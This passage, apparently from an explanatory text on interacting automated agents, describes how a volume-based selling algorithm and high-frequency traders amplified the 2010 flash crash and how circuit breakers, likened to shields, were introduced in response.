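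An algorithm that sells in proportion to trading volume can make such a fall worse. Suppose it sells one contract for every ten that others trade. If other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute, it sells 1,000. If high-frequency traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 50,000, it sells 5,000, although no new buyers have arrived. Its extra sales leave the high-frequency traders with more contracts to get rid of, which can push volume up again.

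The rule treats high volume as a sign that many people want to buy. This may be reasonable on a normal day, but high volume stopped being a reliable sign of demand when other algorithms reacted to the sale. As with the 100 drivers who all switched to the faster route, each agent followed a rule that could have worked if the others had not responded.

Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the industry doubted this account. The market was also already nervous about Greek government debt. In WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the analyst Paul Zubulake took the official report to mean that high-frequency traders were not responsible, although it lists their selling among the pressures that drove the price down. Investigators could reconstruct the order of the trades, but they could not rerun the afternoon without the large sale or without the high-frequency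 traders, so how much each contributed remains uncertain.

Regulators responded to the flash crash with circuit breakers, which stop trading in a share for five minutes if its price has moved by 10 per cent in the previous five (CNN Money, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). Like a shield, a circuit breaker overrides the controllers and needs no model of how they choose their actions, but unlike a shield, it acts only after a large price movement.
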